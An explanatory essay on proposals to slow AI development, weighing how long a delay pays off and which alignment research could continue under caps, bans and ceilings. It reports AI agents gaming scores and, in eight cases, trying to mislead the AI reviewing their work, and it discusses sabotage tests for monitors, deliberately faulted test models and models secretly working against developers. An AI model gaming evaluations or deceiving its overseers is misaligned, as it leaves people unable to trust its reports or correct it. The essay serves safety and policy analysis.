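Carlsmith assumes that individuals die at a rate of 0.75% a year. With a 20% risk from AI (P), waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. For humanity's survival, he instead uses a 0.1% yearly risk from other catastrophes, which lowers the threshold to 0.08 points. He thinks safety research could easily achieve such reductions for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

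The best length of delay depends on how quickly the risk falls. The table is based on an assumed risk that starts at 20% and halves at regular intervals. Governments end the delay when another year would no longer reduce the risk enough to justify waiting.

| Time for the risk to halve | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 years | 12 years |
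| 10 years | 10 years | 38 years |
| 25 years | None | 63 years |

The choice of whose survival to count matters most when safety research is slow. People alive today then gain too little from each year of waiting, while later generations could still benefit from decades of it. The figures also assume that superintelligence would eliminate the other risks immediately. If it eliminated only half of them, longer delays would be justified. If AI made engineered pandemics more likely during the slowdown, waiting would be more dangerous, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He therefore criticises advocates who would keep a pause in place until somebody proves AI is safe, however slow the research.

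Counting only economic output gives a stricter test. With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 2%, all future output is worth about 17 times this year's GDP. If a year's delay costs 60% of GDP, as in Sytsma's median case, it has to reduce the chance of losing everything by about 3.6 percentage points to pay for itself. The threshold is 1.2 points at his 5th percentile and 23 points at his 95th. The real threshold should be lower, because this test gives no value to the lives themselves.

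Using the median figure, someone who puts the total risk at 2% would reject even a one-year delay, because safety work could not reduce that risk by 3.6 points. The AI Futures Project's illustrative reduction from 75% to 40% would justify nearly ten years of delay. A restriction that also stopped most safety research might not pass either test, since it would cause the full delay while doing little to reduce the risk.

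## What safety research could continue

Most people who would accept the drawbacks of a slowdown want to use the time for alignment research. That research needs models to study, compute for experiments and permission to try new methods, and each restriction limits a different one of these.

### Six kinds of research

Under most of the proposals, researchers could still study the internals of existing models, because this takes little more compute than running them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that made a small model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The agents combined safety training with edits to the internal "direction" that controls whether the model refuses a request. Researchers could usefully look for the same direction in larger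 open-weight models and check whether the edit still works. If an agreement banned new open-weight releases, outside researchers could do this only with models that had already been released.

Other researchers deliberately train models to misbehave, so that they know what a detection method should find. Anthropic has developed "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. Researchers could give copies of one model different hidden faults and count how many the adapter reveals. This would fit easily within MIRI's post-training limit. A limit on risk might discourage researchers from building such test models out of the most capable systems.

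Monitoring uses one AI to watch another. Researchers could instruct agents to secretly sabotage a programming task, then measure how often a monitor catches them. This work is mostly inference, so a training cap would hardly affect it. A limit on deployment would leave researchers fewer real conversations to test monitors on.

Theoretical research needs the least compute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing designs for debates between AIs cannot properly combine pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions. Theorists could try to design a debate that can, whatever the limits on chips. A broad research ban might restrict other theoretical work, such as explaining how models generalise, because it could also help developers train models more efficiently.

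New training methods can start very small. Each method in Chen and colleagues' main experiments trained a model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200, which has roughly the same peak speed as an H100. That comes to at most

9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 1,800 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about 1/5,600 of the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval. A compute cap would not stop such a project, but a ban on better training methods might.

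Tests at larger scale are the hardest to preserve. Suppose researchers wanted to train a new model with an anti-deception method from the start, using 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's cap would prohibit the run unless they obtained an exemption. They could still apply the method to a large existing model, but they would not learn how it works when used throughout training.

| Research | MIRI's training cap | 100% inference floor | Broad research ban | Capability ceiling |
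|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internals of existing models | Continues | Stops inside frontier companies | Mostly continues | Continues |
| Misaligned test models | Continues by fine-tuning | Stops inside frontier companies | Continues with known methods | Continues below the ceiling |
| Monitoring | Continues | Continues only for customers' use | Continues | Continues |
| Theory | Continues | Continues on paper | Partly restricted | Continues |
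| New training methods | Continues in small runs | Stops inside frontier companies | Needs an exemption | Continues below the ceiling |
| Tests at larger scale | Mostly limited to existing models | Stops inside frontier companies | Limited to approved methods | Continues below the ceiling |

A yearly R&D cap would permit all six kinds of safety research, but safety researchers would compete with capabilities researchers for the same allowance unless governments reserved a share for them. The AI Futures Project proposes reserving at least 25%.

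### When a year of research is worth most

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want development to stop before more capable systems exist, because dangerous abilities are hard to predict and alignment researchers have made little progress. Developers still cannot prevent jailbreaks or stop models from cheating on tasks and lying to users, and MIRI expects aligning a superintelligence to be far harder.

Calero thinks an early halt would use the time poorly. He defines a "critical window" as the range of capabilities where preparation achieves the most, just before AI becomes seriously dangerous. He gives two reasons why the window for misalignment might be close to the dangerous level. At that point, researchers could experiment on systems that resemble the ones they fear, and AI could help them most.

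Suppose AI would normally pass through the critical window in 12 months. If governments pause all progress for six months before the window, researchers still get 12 months in it, or fewer if developers catch up quickly using the overhang. If governments instead halve the speed of progress throughout the window, researchers get 24 months. Calero would therefore begin the slowdown before the window and continue it until further preparation stopped helping. He would then let capabilities rise a little before slowing progress again.

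His example works well against a six-month pause but less well against MIRI's draft, which has no expiry date. Against a halt of decades, his remaining argument is that research on weaker systems achieves less. He also accepts that waiting near the dangerous level is risky, because somebody could steal or misuse the models. He thinks the wait could do more harm than good unless researchers do useful work during it.

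Plan A's defenders similarly argue that a five-year slowdown, if used well, may reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than a ten-year pause at low capability. A long pause before the transformer existed, for example, might have produced safety research that mostly did not apply to today's models. Using the five years well would mean having capable AI systems do a great deal of safety work and studying the kind of AI that will eventually become dangerous. Developers would also have to accept less efficient but safer methods.

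One of the plan's authors estimates a 95% chance of a great future after ten well-managed years under Plan A, 50% after ten years of harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses from someone who helped write the plan, but on these numbers even a crude slowdown would be much better than none.

The five-year claim depends on two quantities. Let s be the share of early findings that still work on later systems, and m the number of times more a year of research achieves near the dangerous level than at low capability. Ten early years are then worth more than five late ones if

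10 × s > 5 × m.

If researchers are equally productive early on and near the dangerous level, the early pause produces more useful research when over half of its findings carry over. If they are at least twice as productive near the dangerous level, the early pause cannot produce more, even if all its findings carry over. MIRI could reply that the late years are also riskier. With a 2% yearly chance of disaster near the dangerous level, the chance over five years would be almost 10%.

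The two camps partly overlap. Some members of the AI Futures Project think starting aggressive pacing immediately would clearly be good, while others expect it to be neutral or slightly good. Carlsmith regards alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, as the key goal of restraint. He doubts that governments could sustain a halt for several decades, so he would have them set safety standards for each new level of capability and let development continue when developers meet those standards.

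### Whether findings carry over to larger models

Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how much carries over. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a way to train it out of a small model with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, saw their scores on three to five tests and shared results with each other.

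The researchers checked the results in three ways. On a test that the agents had never seen, the top-scoring method outperformed the untrained model on all ten failures. The researchers also applied a selected method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and it still helped. Finally, they used Petri, in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. In these conversations, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, at both sizes. In a separate experiment, improving the score on only one test did not lead to gains that generalised.

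This is good evidence that a fix can still work in a modestly larger model. But a model with a trillion parameters would be more than 140 times as large as the biggest target. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The other study had a less encouraging result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may face the same problem when supervising systems more able than themselves. The agents' score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. If the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong one could answer 80%, a score of 0.75 means that the trained model answers 75% correctly.

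The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude reached a nearly perfect score in five days, far ahead of human researchers. Results on new data were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the best method did twice as well as the human baseline on programming, while the second-best scored 0.75 on new mathematics problems but made performance on programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on its own production model, it found no statistically significant improvement, according to The Decoder.

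A result like that shows that success on small models can be a poor guide to production systems, even after some success on new data. It does not prove that the method had no effect, and one failure is little evidence about alignment research in general. Both studies tested training methods, so they do not show whether findings about models' internals carry over to larger models. According to Anthropic, introspection adapters work on models fine-tuned in very different ways, but that does not establish that they work on much larger ones.

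Together, the results fit Calero's view somewhat better than MIRI's, because they suggest that researchers need access to systems close to the ones they worry about. They do not show that those systems have to be new. Researchers could learn a great deal by testing small-model methods on the largest existing models, and a halt need not prevent such tests.

### How much of the research AI could do

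Whether five late years could be worth more than ten early ones also depends on how much AI can help. To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The recruits submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. For each of the seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

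The comparison favoured the agents. Only they could see their scores and try again, and for each failure the researchers compared the best of roughly 150 agent methods with a handful of human ideas. The scoring also made it hard to succeed in a single attempt. It used the geometric mean of the improvements across several tests, so an idea had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

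The evidence suggests that agents can try far more ideas than people can, at very low cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips that train the target models, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a slightly more capable model, an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and produced a model that scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on this same kind of audit, so the result is weaker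 evidence than the tests on small models.

Researchers could do most of this work under a halt that left existing models in use. Even if a model used a trillion parameters for every token, training it once on 2,400 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/7,000 of MIRI's post-training limit. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would be more of an obstacle unless it exempted safety research. Under that rule, Opus 4.8 was probably too new to use in an August study, since even the earlier Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026.

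The study's main limitation is that it tested only failures that were already well known and easy to measure. Agents cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody has thought to test. Some failures may also appear only when an AI works for several days, which would make each experiment much slower. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals.

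In 2025, Scher and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that AI could solve alignment during a short pause. First, early human-level systems might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones to help would add to the danger. Second, the early systems would have to be aligned, or people would need a way to get honest work out of misaligned ones. MIRI considers each of these unlikely and would not rely on a plan that needs either.

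Chen and colleagues' results weaken the first doubt for familiar failures, but barely for superintelligence. They do not settle the second doubt, because these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe another problem, which could arise even if the AIs doing the research had no hidden goals. Much of alignment research has no clear test of success, and people often misjudge it. An AI that learns from human approval would tend to make mistakes that people don't notice. Copies of the same AI would also tend to share mistakes, which makes it hard to judge how much a large body of their work proves.

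Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly working against its developers. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is trustworthy as if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is trustworthy rise to 1,024 to 1, and the estimated risk falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same unproven assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper. The odds would then be about 2 to 1, and the risk would still be about 33%.

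This is a strong reason not to let AI researchers decide when a slowdown can end, but a weaker reason to keep them from running experiments, since people can check many of the results directly.

### Separating safety from capabilities

Regulators who want to exempt safety research have to recognise it, and weak-to-strong training shows why that is difficult. Wen and colleagues treat it as an alignment problem, because a good method could help people supervise an AI that knows more than they do. But Anthropic tested the methods on mathematics and programming, where a higher score means a more capable model. The same method could also let a developer get better performance from poor training data. An inspector could not tell from the code whether the project was meant to improve safety or capabilities.

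MIRI's list of approved methods would be the simplest remedy to enforce, because inspectors would only have to compare a developer's code with the list. But the list can't include safety methods that don't exist yet. Under the draft, researchers could develop a new method in runs below 10²² FLOP, where the list does not apply, and then seek approval for a larger test. For weak-to-strong training, officials would have to decide whether better mathematics scores were a benefit or a violation, and a cautious official might refuse approval.

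Auditors could judge each project instead. The AI Futures Project suggests one version in which auditors would check that companies used the reserved compute for safety, and estimate how much each company would gain by using the results in its frontier models. Governments would then adjust the amount of reserved compute based on how much the research was advancing capabilities. Companies could study their production models without revealing the code. But auditors would know less than the company about what a result was worth, and much of the research would advance both safety and capabilities.

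The AI Futures Project prefers compulsory publication, which removes most of the private gain from capabilities work. Some incentive remains, because a company that has to spend the reserved compute on published research anyway loses nothing by choosing a project that also improves its own products.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that publication has a more serious drawback. A company might keep its production code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. Researchers would then work on older or simplified models, and their findings may not hold for production models. The weak-to-strong result, for example, disappeared when Anthropic moved to a production model. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete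 records and make sure that any capabilities progress still became public.

That compromise requires some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, but it seems better than any of the three remedies alone. Publication works well for research on small and open-weight models, where companies have few secrets to protect. Confidential access with auditors is probably worth the extra difficulty for experiments on production models. An approved list is most useful as a final check before anybody uses a new method in a very large run.

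### What would settle the dispute

Companies could use existing models to test how well safety findings carry over to later ones. They could apply safety methods developed on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next two or three and measure how much of the improvement remained. If well over half remained after several generations, early research would look much more valuable. If most of it disappeared, Calero and the AI Futures Project would have a stronger case for working close to the dangerous level. Researchers should run the same test on findings about models' internals.

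A second experiment could measure how much alignment researchers' productivity rises with better AI. Similar teams could work on the same problem with AI assistants from different generations. For research that is hard to judge, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished projects that the AI has not seen, or tasks that experts can mark reliably but non-experts cannot. The results would show whether AI also helps with problems that are hard to score.

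Calero accepts that a complete pause could be right if dangerous abilities arrive without good warning signs, or if research does not become much more productive as those abilities approach. Companies could check the warning signs by publishing forecasts of each new model's abilities and failures before training it. If serious abilities that nobody had forecast kept appearing, stopping early would be safer, even if researchers had to work with less relevant models.

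Governments could also use a halt to learn whether safety research needs more capable systems. Every six months, independent researchers could test new safety methods on the largest existing models, using failures that the methods' inventors had not seen. As long as the methods kept improving, there would be little reason to build more capable systems for research. If progress stalled for a year or two while important questions remained open, the case for a small, controlled increase in capability would be much stronger.
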